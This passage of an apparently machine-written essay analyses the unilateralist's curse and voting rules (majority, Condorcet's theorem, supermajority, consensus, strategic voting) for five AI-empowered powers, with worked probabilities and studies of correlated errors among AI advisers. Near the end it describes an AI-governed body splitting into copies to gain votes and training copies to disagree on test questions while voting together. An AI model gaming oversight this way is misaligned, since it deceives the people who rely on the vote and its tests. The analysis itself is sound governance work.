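Bostrom and colleagues expect the norm to help somewhat even when predictions are inaccurate, provided that the most optimistic actors realise they are unusually optimistic. The table supports this. With a weight of a quarter, predicted voting does about as well as the Bayesian threshold and requires no calculation. The protection weakens quickly at higher weights, and the most optimistic power makes the largest error because its own estimate is furthest from the middle. Projection causes the same problem in the spoiler case, where the most pessimistic power imagines a majority against a good initiative and blocks it.

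A power can reduce the error by finding out what its rivals think, and public assessments would make that easier. If each power keeps its assessment secret, the third norm is little better than having no norm.

### Who belongs to the group

Both voting norms count only the actors who can take the initiative. These actors are often easy to identify, but counting only them can produce results that few people would accept. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the people cleared to read the papers presumably thought that leaking them would not serve the common good. If Ellsberg had decided by imagining a vote among those people, he would have had to keep quiet.

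Bostrom and colleagues reply that the relevant group may include people who are unable to act. Many outsiders, such as members of the American public, might have voted for the leak. In another of their examples, two of the three agents who can take an initiative favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect think it harmful, so it seems odd to let the three decide.

A wider vote also has a statistical advantage, because it would include those who chose not to develop the means to act. Suppose that twenty powers assess a harmful initiative with the same distribution of errors as in the five-power case, and only those with favourable estimates build the necessary technology. About three will build it, and a vote restricted to them will be unanimously in favour. The other seventeen, who correctly judged the initiative to be harmful, will have no vote.

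A wider vote may include outsiders who lack the information they need, and giving it to them may amount to taking the action being voted on. If a few virologists know how to make HIV spread through the air, they can't poll the public on whether to publish the method. The 2013 working paper suggests that the virologists imagine a world in which the public already knows the method, and ask whether that public would vote to release it in the real world, where it is still secret. This is hard to imagine, and the table shows how easily people attribute their own opinions to an imagined electorate.

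The reply about Ellsberg also risks making the principle too flexible, because anyone who wants to act can look for a group that would approve. A better reply is that officials who had planned or defended the war had their own reasons for secrecy, so their silence was weak evidence against the leak. The same reply applies to the governments that guarded the secret of the hydrogen bomb.

The 2013 working paper raises a related worry that the principle might strengthen groups that are already powerful. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by withdrawing. Society is better off if each boss leaves as soon as he thinks it best. But if the bosses believe that they serve the common good, then under the principle none of them should spoil the arrangement alone, and the cartel survives. Five powers with advanced AI could be in the same position. A norm that helps them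 restrain each other would also help them stay united against everyone else, and a vote among only the five would not distinguish between the two.

Agreement among a few powers is also a weak safeguard. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes a variant in which no advocate can start a movement alone but any two can. Neither is acting unilaterally, so the principle as worded doesn't restrain them. If any two of the five powers could take the harmful initiative together, there would be an 18.1% chance that at least two favoured it, which is a higher risk than leaving the decision to one power.

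### The record of useful dissenters

The best-known objection to the principle is that much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who defied the opinion of the day. The 2013 working paper calls it embarrassing that the principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the view that the Earth moves around the Sun. It adds that Galileo's case may not fit the model, since it is unclear whether many others could have done what he did, or whether everyone involved cared only about the common good.

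Bostrom and colleagues have several replies. People may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures because the successes, though rarer, were more spectacular. Or humanity may have been lucky, even over centuries of good results, because those results were not independent. If they all depended on whether science and innovation would turn out to be beneficial, one lucky outcome would account for them all.

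A third possibility is that the curse offset an opposite bias. If scholars in past centuries deferred far too much to authority, a tendency towards unilateral action would have brought them closer to the right level of deference. The practical advice depends on which explanation is correct. People should adopt the principle now if the explanation is luck, but if it is an opposite bias that still exists, removing the curse alone could make matters worse.

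A simpler reply, which needs no theory of history, is that a good record for unilateral action is a reason to expect new initiatives to be better, and so to lower the threshold for acting, but not to remove it. If good initiatives are three times as common as harmful ones, the best threshold for the five powers falls from 1.14 to 0.92.

A blunter criticism, common on internet forums, is that unilateral action is mostly good because the pressure to conform is already strong. Dissenters risk losing friends, funding and sometimes their freedom, and few people find a better way of doing things in the first place. On this view, a further norm of conformity would only add to that pressure.

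The five-power case shows that this could matter a great deal. Suppose that fear of criticism already leads each power to demand an estimate of 1.14, which is enough to control the curse. If the powers overlook this and add the full correction on top, they will act only on estimates above 2.28. The harmful initiative then almost never goes ahead, but the good one also fails to go ahead in 59% of cases. The average payoff falls to +0.20, slightly below the +0.21 that powers get with no correction at all. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the principle would do harm where a group already leans against unilateral action. Its wording offers some protection because it sets a level to reach, so a power already at that level has no further reduction to make.

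The heroes cited against the principle of conformity are often poor tests of it. Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, defied people with monstrous aims, so those people's opposition was no evidence about the common good.

### Institutions that already limit the damage

Armstrong asks where the curse still matters after the effects of institutions are taken into account. Many institutions make use of people's errors. Markets, for example, encourage founders to pursue projects that most people think are worthless, and most of these projects do turn out to be worthless. The curse gives a founder good reason to doubt that a project will succeed, but it doesn't follow that society would be better off without founders. Courts, politics and academia also benefit from biased advocates by having them argue against each other.

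Armstrong's exceptions are cases where these arrangements fail. Researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous to study them answered their critics with internal reviews and reviews by colleagues with similar priorities. Those reviews had developed for ordinary research, and nobody had reason to think they could handle a small chance of an enormous disaster. Governments in the 1920s could not have caught the harm from leaded petrol, so the engineer who introduced it should have taken much more care himself. Regulators can usually correct a small company's mistake, but they may never manage to withdraw a popular, harmful product that a large technology company has brought to a huge number of people at once. Armstrong concludes that the large company shouldn't rely on its own first judgment, but not that it must hold back.

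### Irreversible steps by a handful of powers

The historical objection rests mostly on initiatives that others could test, ignore or undo. An astronomer with a mistaken theory, for example, does little damage. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* points out that freedom to act alone can also be beneficial when the downsides fall on the actor and everyone shares the benefits.

Reversibility makes a large difference in the five-power case. If the powers can catch a harmful initiative early enough that its harm is less than about a tenth of the gain from a good one, naive powers do better than powers that use the 1.14 threshold, because they miss almost no good initiatives. If the harm is permanent and ten times as large as the gain, naive powers lose 2.39 per initiative on average, while the same threshold yields a gain of 0.08, and a higher one would do better still. Centuries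 of failures that did little harm and successes that brought large gains therefore provide little evidence about how to choose when the harm would be large and permanent.

The argument from existing pressure is harder to dismiss. Churches, employers and governments could punish past dissenters. No one can punish a post-AGI power in that way, but its leaders may still fear blame, as participants did in experiments by Lewis and colleagues.

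*Unilateralist*, Baldava's student simulation of one of their experiments, gives rough figures. Only one of two boxes contains a prize, and the group opens box A unless at least one member insists on box B. Each member receives a private hint with a stated reliability and decides how reliable a hint must be before insisting on B. In Baldava's approximation of the data, the average member of a group of five demands about 76% reliability when the prize is one cent and 80% when it is a dollar. The equilibrium is about 83%, so the average member is nearly cautious enough. In a group of fifty, the average barely rises, while the equilibrium is about 97%.

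These are a student's fitted values for a game with tiny prizes, so we can't infer from them how governments behave. But they do show a weakness in the argument from existing pressure. Baldava's simulated members vary widely (the standard deviation is 13.5 points), so the least cautious of five would typically insist on box B at about 65%. Pressure to conform may bring the average power close to the right level of caution, but the power that takes the initiative is likely to be the one that feels the pressure least.

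## Majority voting

A majority vote takes the decision away from the power with the highest estimate and makes it depend on the median estimate. Among five powers, majority rule is the k-of-n rule with k = 3, so the initiative goes ahead only if at least three estimates are above zero. This happens exactly when the median, the third-highest estimate, is above zero.

In the five-power case, the highest estimate is too high by 1.16 on average. The median is as likely to be too low as too high, and its error has a standard deviation of 0.54, compared with 1 for a single power. One extreme estimate does little damage, because a power that overrates the initiative by ten units still has only one vote. If one power favoured every initiative and could act alone, the harmful initiative would always go ahead. Under majority rule, it would go ahead only if at least two of the other four powers mistakenly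 favoured it too, which happens 12.1% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues add that voting reduces systematic bias as well, provided the voters' biases are at least partly independent. A lone pessimist also has only one vote, so majority rule deals with the spoiler case too.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the classic result about such votes in 1785. It assumes that the voters share a goal, so that one of two answers is correct for all of them, that each voter is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and that their errors are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right the more voters there are, and the probability approaches 1 as their number grows. For an odd number of voters n,

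P(majority right) = sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k voters out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right.

Each of the five powers is right 84.1% of the time. Exactly three are wrong in 2.8% of cases, exactly four in 0.3%, and all five in 0.01%. A majority therefore approves the harmful initiative 3.1% of the time and the good one 96.9%.

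| Voters | Majority approves the harmful initiative | Majority approves the good initiative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 93.2% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 9 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

Majority voting has an average payoff of +0.47, compared with +0.43 for the Bayesian threshold and +0.34 for a single power. It still errs in close calls. At a true value of −0.5, the majority is wrong 17.5% of the time, compared with 84.2% for free unilateral action.

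Voting also works when the powers have only yes-or-no verdicts, which the Bayesian correction handles badly. In the group of 15 agents whose signals were 75% accurate, rational agents acting separately let the bad initiative through 42.6% of the time, compared with 1.7% under a majority vote. The powers don't have to know how strong the evidence is, how many rivals are undecided or what their silence means, but they do have to hold the vote and obey it.

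### How accurate the voters are

If voters are wrong more often than right, the theorem works in reverse, and adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. When each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority vote among five is right 31.7% of the time, and among 25 only 15.4%. The five powers would be in this position with the harmful initiative if each overrated it by about 1.25 on average.

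A good overall record is weak evidence that a group will vote well on the rare initiative that could be catastrophic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) distinguishes general competence from competence in particular circumstances, and describes a "problem of incredible truths": voters can be reliable in general but bad at recognising a truth so specific that it looks unlikely. A small risk of an extreme disaster, one of the cases in which Armstrong expects the curse to matter, may well be such a truth. Suppose that one initiative in twenty is harmful, and that each power recognises 98% of the good ones but only 40% of the harmful ones. Each power is right 95% of the time, yet would approve 60% of the harmful initiatives, and a majority of five would approve 68%.

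Unequal accuracy calls for unequal weights. Suppose that good and harmful initiatives are equally likely and the stakes are the same either way. A "yes" from a voter who is right with probability p multiplies the odds that the initiative is good by p / (1 − p), and a "no" divides them by the same amount. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so if errors are independent the best rule gives each voter the weight

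w = ln(p / (1 − p))

and approves the initiative if the "yes" votes outweigh the "no" votes. A voter who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight. (If the harm would be larger than the gain, the "yes" votes have to win by a margin, which is the argument for thresholds above one half.)

The five powers are equally accurate, so they get equal weights. If one of them halved the standard deviation of its errors, it would be right 97.7% of the time. Its weight would rise to 3.76, against 1.67 for each of the others, so it would be outvoted only when all four others opposed it. Weighting would reduce the majority vote's error rate only slightly, from 1.7% to 1.2%. Weighting helps more when the voters differ more in accuracy. With one voter who is right 95% of the time and four who are right 70% of the time, an equal vote is wrong 9.7% of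 the time, almost twice as often as the best voter alone, while a weighted vote is wrong 4.6% of the time.

Powers would have great trouble agreeing on these weights. An unprecedented initiative has no track record from which to measure accuracy, and every power has a reason to claim that its analysts are the best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related argument by David Estlund, who grants that some people judge better than others but denies that anyone can identify them with enough certainty to justify their rule to everyone else. Equal votes are a reasonable default for powers of roughly similar ability. Even if one power had better judgment, the formula would give it more weight than the other four combined in the five-power case only if it were right more than 99.87% of the time.

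### Errors in common

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another as they vote, but they may still have seen the same evidence, learned the same methods and started from the same hypotheses. If so, anything that misleads one voter tends to mislead the rest.

To see the effect, divide each power's error into a part that all the powers share and a part of its own:

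error = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × own part

Both parts are normal with standard deviation 1, and ρ is the correlation between any two powers' errors. As the number of voters grows, their own parts cancel out in the median, but the shared part remains. An unlimited electorate therefore approves an initiative worth −1 whenever √ρ × shared part exceeds 1, which has the probability

1 − F(1 / √ρ)

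With ρ = 0.5, this is 7.9%. Li and Hai (2026) derive the general formula in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* and show that the floor is above zero for any positive correlation of this kind.

| Correlation between errors | Majority of five approves the harmful initiative | Unlimited voters approve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 7.1% | 2.3% |
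| 0.5 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 0.75 | 13.5% | 12.4% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Correlation reduces the danger of unilateral action but also weakens the protection a vote gives. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of five naive powers takes the harmful initiative falls from 57.8% to 41.4%, while the majority's error rate rises from 3.1% to 10.6%. The vote is still much safer, but even an unlimited number of voters would lower its error rate by less than three percentage points.

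Voters can also copy an "opinion leader". In an older model, each voter does so with some probability and otherwise judges independently. Karge (2026) proves in *Bridging Dependence* that if the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is the square of that probability. If voters follow the leader half the time, the correlation is only 0.25, which understates how much they depend on the leader.

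In this model, when the leader is wrong, a voter can be right only by ignoring the leader and judging correctly. At the accuracy of the five powers, most voters do so if each follows the leader less than 40.6% of the time, so a large enough electorate corrects the leader's mistakes. Above that level, a large electorate repeats them. If five powers follow the leader half the time, they approve the harmful initiative 10.6% of the time, and adding voters who behave the same way raises this towards 15.9%. Whether a larger electorate helps therefore depends on both the source and the strength of the correlation between votes.

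Shared errors also change how strongly a lopsided vote suggests that the majority is right. When voters are independent and equally accurate, that probability depends only on the margin, because each "yes" cancels a "no". A 3–2 vote among the five powers is right 84.1% of the time, no more often than a single power, while a 5–0 vote is right 99.98% of the time. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives an example with fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% when the vote is 8–6.

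Split votes are normal even when the procedure is working. Five fully independent powers would split in 58% of votes, so a government that treats every dissent as a sign of failure would discard many good decisions. Unanimity deserves less trust when errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, all five powers approve the harmful initiative 1.5% of the time, compared with about 0.01% if they are independent.

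### When the advisers are AI models

Powers with advanced AI would probably use it to assess initiatives, so whether they make the same errors may depend on how similar their models are. Tests of AI panels suggest that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. He compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, while independent voters with the same individual records would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. To express the loss, Kohli used a standard formula for the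 number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here φ, the average correlation between the models' errors, was 0.39. At that correlation, the nine models are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models could not raise the total above 2.6. Weighting votes by accuracy helped little. Established methods of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the correct answers.

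Many of the sentences were ambiguous, so a shared "error" may sometimes have been a defensible reading that most people rejected. Li and Hai used questions with clearer answers, such as whether a program works or a mathematical solution is correct, and collected 174,384 votes from 28 models. Openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6, measured the same way as ρ in the table. At that correlation, a majority of five would approve the harmful initiative 11.8% of the time. Repeated answers from one model had a median correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three such answers barely improved decisions.

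These are short questions with known answers, and newer models have replaced several of those tested. It is uncertain how far the results apply to judgments about an unprecedented technology. But that is no reason to assume that models err independently, and buying them from different suppliers may not make their errors independent. After allowing for differences in ability and subject, Li and Hai could not establish that models from the same family shared more errors than models from different families. Powers would have to measure the overlap by testing their advisers on the same questions and comparing the mistakes.

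### Voting against one's own judgment

Condorcet's calculation assumes that all voters report their honest opinion. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that honest voting can be irrational even when everyone wants the same outcome. As with unilateral action, a voter should consider only the situation in which its choice matters, which under majority rule is when the other four powers are split 2–2.

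In the five-power case, the two favourable judgments cancel the two unfavourable ones, so each power should vote as it thinks. This changes when one kind of judgment is stronger evidence than the other. Suppose that assessors are prone to false alarms, reporting unfavourably on 90% of harmful initiatives but also on 40% of good ones. They are still right more often than not in both cases, so Condorcet's theorem applies to honest votes. A power that considers only its own unfavourable report should think the initiative 31% likely to be good and oppose it. But if the others are voting honestly and are split 2–2, two of them have favourable reports, which harmful initiatives rarely produce. Those two reports outweigh the three unfavourable ones and make the initiative 76% likely to be good, so the power should vote "yes" despite its own report.

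If every power reasons this way, all five vote "yes" regardless of their reports, and the result contains no information. The reasoning then fails, because it depends on the others voting honestly.

McLennan (1998) replied that a group with a common interest always has a good equilibrium. The combination of strategies that gives the group its highest expected payoff must be an equilibrium, because if one member could do better by changing its own strategy, the whole group would do better, and the combination would not have been the best one. It must also do at least as well as honest voting, since honest voting is one of the possible combinations. Armstrong's later theorem about identical unilateral agents rests on a similar idea. *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury* (Peleg and Zamir, 2010) uses McLennan's result to analyse strategic voters whose information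 may be correlated in any way.

The false-alarm example has such an equilibrium. One power always votes "yes" and the other four vote honestly, so any two favourable reports among the four are enough for a majority. This raises the average payoff from +0.34 to +0.38. A simpler solution is to change the rule so that two "yes" votes out of five suffice. Honest voting then becomes rational for everyone, and the payoff rises to +0.42. Strategic voting therefore arises partly because the threshold doesn't suit the evidence.

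McLennan's argument proves that a good equilibrium exists but doesn't show the powers how to find it. There are also worse equilibria, including the one that Duggan and Martinelli found among jurors, in which everyone approves regardless of the evidence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons to doubt that real voters vote so strategically. They may not think of it, discussion before the vote may make it unnecessary, and many people value voting sincerely for its own sake. That last motive is strongest in large electorates, where one vote almost never decides the outcome. But among five powers, a vote is decisive 10.7% of the time when the others vote honestly, so a government would have good reason to consider voting strategically.

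### Who votes, and with how many votes

The theorem takes the list of voters as given, but powers without a shared authority would have to negotiate it. They might propose weighting votes by population, wealth or computing capacity. Fairness or bargaining strength may justify such weights, but they make the vote more accurate only to the extent that they correlate with good judgment. A state with more computing capacity might assess the initiative better, or it might have more to gain from it.

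Powers that have given up the capability should generally keep their votes. If they gave it up because they judged the initiative harmful, excluding them leaves only the powers that favoured it. In the five-power case, the harmful initiative would then go ahead 57.8% of the time, the same as with no vote, compared with 3.1% if all five vote. Restricting the vote to powers with the capability also gives every power a reason to build the technology, so that it has a say in whether anyone uses it.

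However, an old refusal may rest on outdated evidence, and a power with no programme of its own may not know enough to reassess it. This lack of knowledge also limits how far the electorate should expand. If dozens of states without their own assessors get a vote, many will follow a powerful ally. Karge's model implies that if they do so often enough, the extra votes reinforce the ally's mistakes. These states would still have a moral claim to vote on something that will affect them, but their votes would add little evidence.

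Whether a power that will ignore the result gets a vote may not affect the risk. Bostrom and colleagues mention two possible reasons for excluding it, without settling the question: the others give up some of their freedom to decide while the holdout doesn't, and exclusion might encourage compliance. In the five-power case, suppose the holdout acts whenever its own estimate is favourable and the other four obey the vote. If three approvals are necessary either way, the harmful initiative goes ahead 17.0% of the time whether or not the holdout votes. When the holdout is in favour, it acts regardless of the vote, and when it is against, three of the other four must approve whether or not it has a vote. Exclusion therefore penalises the holdout but reduces the risk only if the threat of losing its vote persuades it to obey.

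A company or AI-governed body could also manipulate a vote by dividing itself into several formally separate bodies that run the same model and demanding a vote for each. Suppose the power that favours every initiative does this while the other four vote honestly.

| Votes held by the power that always approves | Harmful initiative goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 12.1% |
| 3 of 7 | 49.9% |
| 5 of 9 | 100% |

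Even an honest power that votes through copies of itself makes the group less accurate, because the copies share its errors. With three votes out of seven, it raises the group's error rate from 3.1% to 8.0%, and with five out of nine it decides every outcome alone. Li and Hai's results for repeated answers from one model suggest that the extra votes from such copies would add hardly any evidence.

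The powers could defend against this by fixing each one's share of the vote in advance, so that a body that splits has to divide its share among the parts. This works if everyone can tell which bodies belong together, but successors could claim to have become independent, and slight changes to a model might make two copies look like different advisers. The powers could instead use a formula like Kohli's to discount the votes of voters whose errors overlap. But two unrelated states that bought the same model could then lose influence even though neither had tried to cheat, and a power could train its copies to disagree on test questions while voting together on the initiative that matters.

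## Consensus and supermajority requirements

A consensus rule gives every member a veto. A body that splits into several copies can win a majority vote, but the extra votes don't help it under a consensus rule, because its rivals must also consent. A supermajority rule requires more approvals than a simple majority but fewer than all, such as four out of five.

The table shows how each extra approval changes the chance that harmful and good initiatives pass in the five-power case. Its last three columns give the average payoff per initiative for different ratios of harm to gain, assuming half of all initiatives are good.

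| Approvals required | Harmful initiative passes | Good initiative passes | Payoff if harm equals gain | Payoff if harm is 10 times the gain | Payoff if harm is 1,000 times the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | 99.99% | +0.21 | −2.39 | −289 |
| 2 | 18.1% | 99.7% | +0.41 | −0.41 | −90 |
| 3 | 3.1% | 96.9% | +0.47 | +0.33 | −15 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 81.9% | +0.41 | +0.40 | −0.97 |
| 5 | 0.01% | 42.2% | +0.21 | +0.21 | +0.16 |

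Requiring a fourth approval stops about nine-tenths of the harmful initiatives that a majority would let through, but it also lowers the share of good initiatives approved by 15 percentage points. Requiring a fifth prevents little further harm and lowers that share by another 40 points.

### How many approvals to require

Let c be the harm from a harmful initiative divided by the gain from a good one, and let p be the chance that a power judges correctly, which is 84.1%. Raising the requirement from k approvals to k + 1 changes the outcome only if exactly k powers approve. The chance of that is

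C(5, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(5 − k) for a good initiative

C(5, k) × (1 − p)^k × p^(5 − k) for a harmful one

If the two kinds are equally common, the stricter rule is better when c times the second number exceeds the first, which simplifies to

c > (p / (1 − p))^(2k − 5)

Here p / (1 − p) is about 5.3. Requiring four approvals is therefore better than requiring three once the harm is more than 5.3 times the gain, and requiring consensus is better than requiring four only once the harm is more than 149 times the gain. Above about 4,200 times the gain, the powers do best to refuse even when all five approve.

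The right side of the formula is also the odds that an initiative with exactly k approvals is good. A 3–2 vote in favour gives odds of 5.3 to 1, and a 4–1 vote gives 149 to 1. The powers should go ahead if those odds are higher than c. When harmful initiatives are rare, the odds improve and the case for a strict rule weakens. If only one initiative in twenty is harmful, c has to exceed about 100 before requiring four approvals is better than requiring three.

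These thresholds assume accurate and independent powers. Strict rules become worthwhile much sooner when the powers are less accurate or make the same mistakes.

| Powers | Four approvals beat three | Consensus beats four approvals | Refusing everything beats consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.1% accurate, independent | c above 5.3 | c above 149 | c above 4,200 |
| 70% accurate, independent | c above 2.3 | c above 12.7 | c above 69 |
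| 84.1% accurate, errors correlated at 0.5 | c above 1.8 | c above 6.3 | c above 39 |

The last row matters most for powers that rely on similar AI advisers. A 4–1 vote is strong evidence that an initiative is good if the voters' errors are independent. But if their errors are correlated, the four in favor may have made the same mistake, so the single dissent deserves more attention.

Unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a near-unanimous vote. *When Consensus Acquits* analyses courts whose judges may have been captured, meaning that someone has secured their votes in advance. A captured court is hardest to tell from an honest one when the verdict is unanimous, so the best rule is to acquit when every judge votes to convict and to convict when there is a little dissent. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, had such a rule.

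The same reasoning applies to the five powers. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something, such as a manipulated model they all use, makes all five approve an initiative whether or not it is good. The odds that a unanimously approved initiative is good then fall from about 4,200:1 to 42:1, while the odds after a 4–1 vote stay at 149:1. If c is 100, the powers should proceed after a 4–1 vote but not after a unanimous one. Governments are unlikely to sign a treaty with that rule, but they could agree that a unanimous "yes" triggers an extra check on where their advice came from.

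### Irreversible steps and the option to wait

In the formula, c is the harm divided by the gain because a refusal permanently loses the whole gain. More generally, c is the harm from a wrong approval divided by the benefit lost through a wrong refusal, so it depends on how long each mistake lasts. Suppose a good initiative brings one unit of benefit a year for fifty years, and a harmful one does one unit of damage a year for the same period. If both decisions are permanent, c is 1 and a simple majority is best. If the powers can correct a wrong refusal after two years but can never undo a wrong approval, c is 25 and they should require four approvals.

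A refusal, unlike an irreversible approval, has what economists call option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open, if the powers can later learn more and change their minds. Requiring consensus is therefore a smaller drawback than the first table suggests, because the powers can vote again on a good initiative that fails once. The next table shows the results if they vote up to three times, with new and independent evidence each time, and stop as soon as an initiative passes.

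| Approvals required | Harmful passes in one vote | Good passes in one vote | Harmful passes within three votes | Good passes within three votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1% | 96.9% | 9.0% | 99.997% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 81.9% | 0.8% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 42.2% | 0.03% | 80.6% |

Three votes under consensus pass almost as many good initiatives as a single vote under the four-approval rule, with about a ninth of the risk. After ten votes, consensus passes 99.6% of the good initiatives and 0.1% of the harmful ones. So if delay does little harm and the evidence keeps improving, the powers can use a very strict rule and lose few good initiatives. But if they vote again on the same evidence, an honest second vote gives the same result as the first, and voting again mainly gives supporters more time to wear down the objectors.

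The case for caution depends on which mistake the powers could still correct, and waiting can also be the irreversible choice. A programme to contain an epidemic achieves little after the disease has spread everywhere, and a measure to stop a rival's dangerous project has to come before the project finishes. If a wrong refusal lasts fifty years and the powers can reverse a wrong approval after two, c is 1/25, and two approvals out of five are enough. If a wrong refusal does more than 149 times as much harm as a wrong approval, any one power should be free to act.

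Many initiatives contain both reversible and irreversible steps. The parties could let a majority approve a small trial that they can stop, and require consensus for the full release. This works only if the trial is reversible, which they may dispute.

### Strategic approval

The tables assume that each power votes according to its own judgment. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that when voters are strategic, a unanimity rule can lead to more of the mistakes it is meant to prevent.

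In one example, a jury convicts only if all twelve members agree. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent can change the verdict only if the other eleven vote to convict. Those eleven votes would be evidence of guilt, which gives the juror a reason to vote "guilty" too. If many jurors reason this way, they can convict an innocent person whom several of them privately thought innocent.

In the five-power case, going ahead corresponds to conviction and a harmful initiative to an innocent defendant. Suppose each power receives only a yes-or-no verdict from its assessors, and the possible harm and gain are equal. A power with an unfavourable verdict can block the initiative only if the other four approve. If those four voted according to their verdicts, the initiative is 149 times as likely to be good as harmful, and the power should approve it despite its own verdict. The equilibrium is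 to randomise, as with unilateral action on yes-or-no evidence, and a power with an unfavourable verdict approves 53.7% of the time.

| Powers with a veto | Harmful passes, honest votes | Harmful passes, strategic votes | Good passes, honest votes | Good passes, strategic votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 5.7% | 59.6% | 69.0% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 8.5% | 42.2% | 68.3% |
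| 20 | almost 0% | 11.7% | 3.2% | 67.9% |

When powers vote strategically, giving more of them a veto makes the harmful initiative more likely to pass, because each power relies more on the others to have judged correctly. Under consensus, five strategic powers let it through 8.5% of the time, compared with 3.1% under majority rule, and block far more good initiatives. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that, as the group grows, both kinds of mistake become vanishingly rare under any rule that requires a fixed share of the votes, except unanimity.

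This is a serious objection to consensus between powers that regard harm and gain as roughly equal, but such powers should not choose consensus. If c is above 149, a power with an unfavourable verdict should veto even if the other four honestly approve, because odds of 149 to 1 are not good enough. Honest voting is then an equilibrium. More generally, when verdicts are independent and yes-or-no, honest voting is an equilibrium under whichever rule suits the stakes. The danger is a mismatch between the rule and a government's own view of the stakes. If the treaty assumes that c is 500 and one government privately thinks it is 20, that government has a reason to approve against its own evidence.

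Better evidence also reduces the damage. When harm and gain are equal and each power has a numerical estimate rather than only a verdict, strategic voters use the Bayesian threshold for spoiler cases, −1.14. The good initiative then passes 92.2% of the time and the harmful one 5.3%. The average payoff is +0.43, which is twice that of honest voting under consensus but still below the +0.47 of a majority vote.

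Consensus, like majority rule, has an equilibrium in which votes carry no information. In this equilibrium, each veto holder vetoes everything because it expects the others to, so five governments that agree about the common good could reject every proposal for years.

### Hung juries and discussion

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) replies that the result depends on leaving out mistrials and communication. The 1997 working paper of the same name adds each in turn and identifies general conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium. In those equilibria, unanimity leads to fewer mistakes than any other rule.

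A real jury that fails to convict does not automatically acquit, since the trial can also end in a mistrial. Povilonis (2026) reports that in forty-nine American states, a jury in a serious criminal case must be unanimous both to convict and to acquit, and is otherwise hung. A juror's vote therefore matters in two situations, when all the others want to convict and when all the others want to acquit. In either situation, a dissent hangs the jury. The others' votes suggest guilt in the first situation and innocence in the second, so a juror no longer has a one-sided reason to vote "guilty".

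The five powers could copy this arrangement by voting until they unanimously approved or unanimously rejected an initiative. With honest votes and new, independent evidence in each round, they would need 2.4 rounds on average and would reach the right answer in 99.98% of cases. But a unanimous rejection would have to be final, and sovereign governments can't easily promise never to reopen a question. Most international vetoes can block only approval, just as a juror in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model can block a conviction but not an acquittal.

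The more practical remedy is for the powers to compare their verdicts before voting. If they agree about the goal and about c, they can then all reach the same conclusion and vote the same way, so it makes no difference whether the rule requires three approvals or five. Discussion also removes the guessing about what the others have seen that led to strategic approval.

This works less well if the powers disagree about c. A government that would accept a larger risk than its rivals has to win over the most cautious of them, so it has a reason to hide unfavourable evidence, and the cautious government has a reason to hide favourable evidence. Feddersen said in an interview with Chen (2002), published in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity seems to promote discussion less well than some people had thought. But when discussion takes time and effort, a group may stop talking once it has enough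 votes. A consensus rule at least prevents supporters from stopping before they have heard every objector.

### How people vote and which rules they choose

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, which tested groups with and without deliberation before the vote, the theory fitted individual votes better than group decisions. Small differences in behaviour can explain such a gap, because the probability of a unanimous mistake is the product of the individual probabilities. If powers with unfavourable verdicts approved half as often as the equilibrium requires, the harmful initiative would pass 0.8% of the time instead of 8.5%. Consensus would then let through less harm than majority rule, as its supporters expect, and this is quite likely in practice. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries and a higher standard of proof than earlier work, places its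 results in a body of research where people vote strategically but generally less than the theory predicts.

Governments might vote strategically even though nobody can tell them how accurate their assessors are. In *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, Li and Suzuki (2015) gave participants no explicit probabilities and found that they could still vote strategically. Voting in turn may not prevent this either, since other theorists have shown that the same strategic equilibrium can exist when voters announce their votes one after another as when they vote at once.

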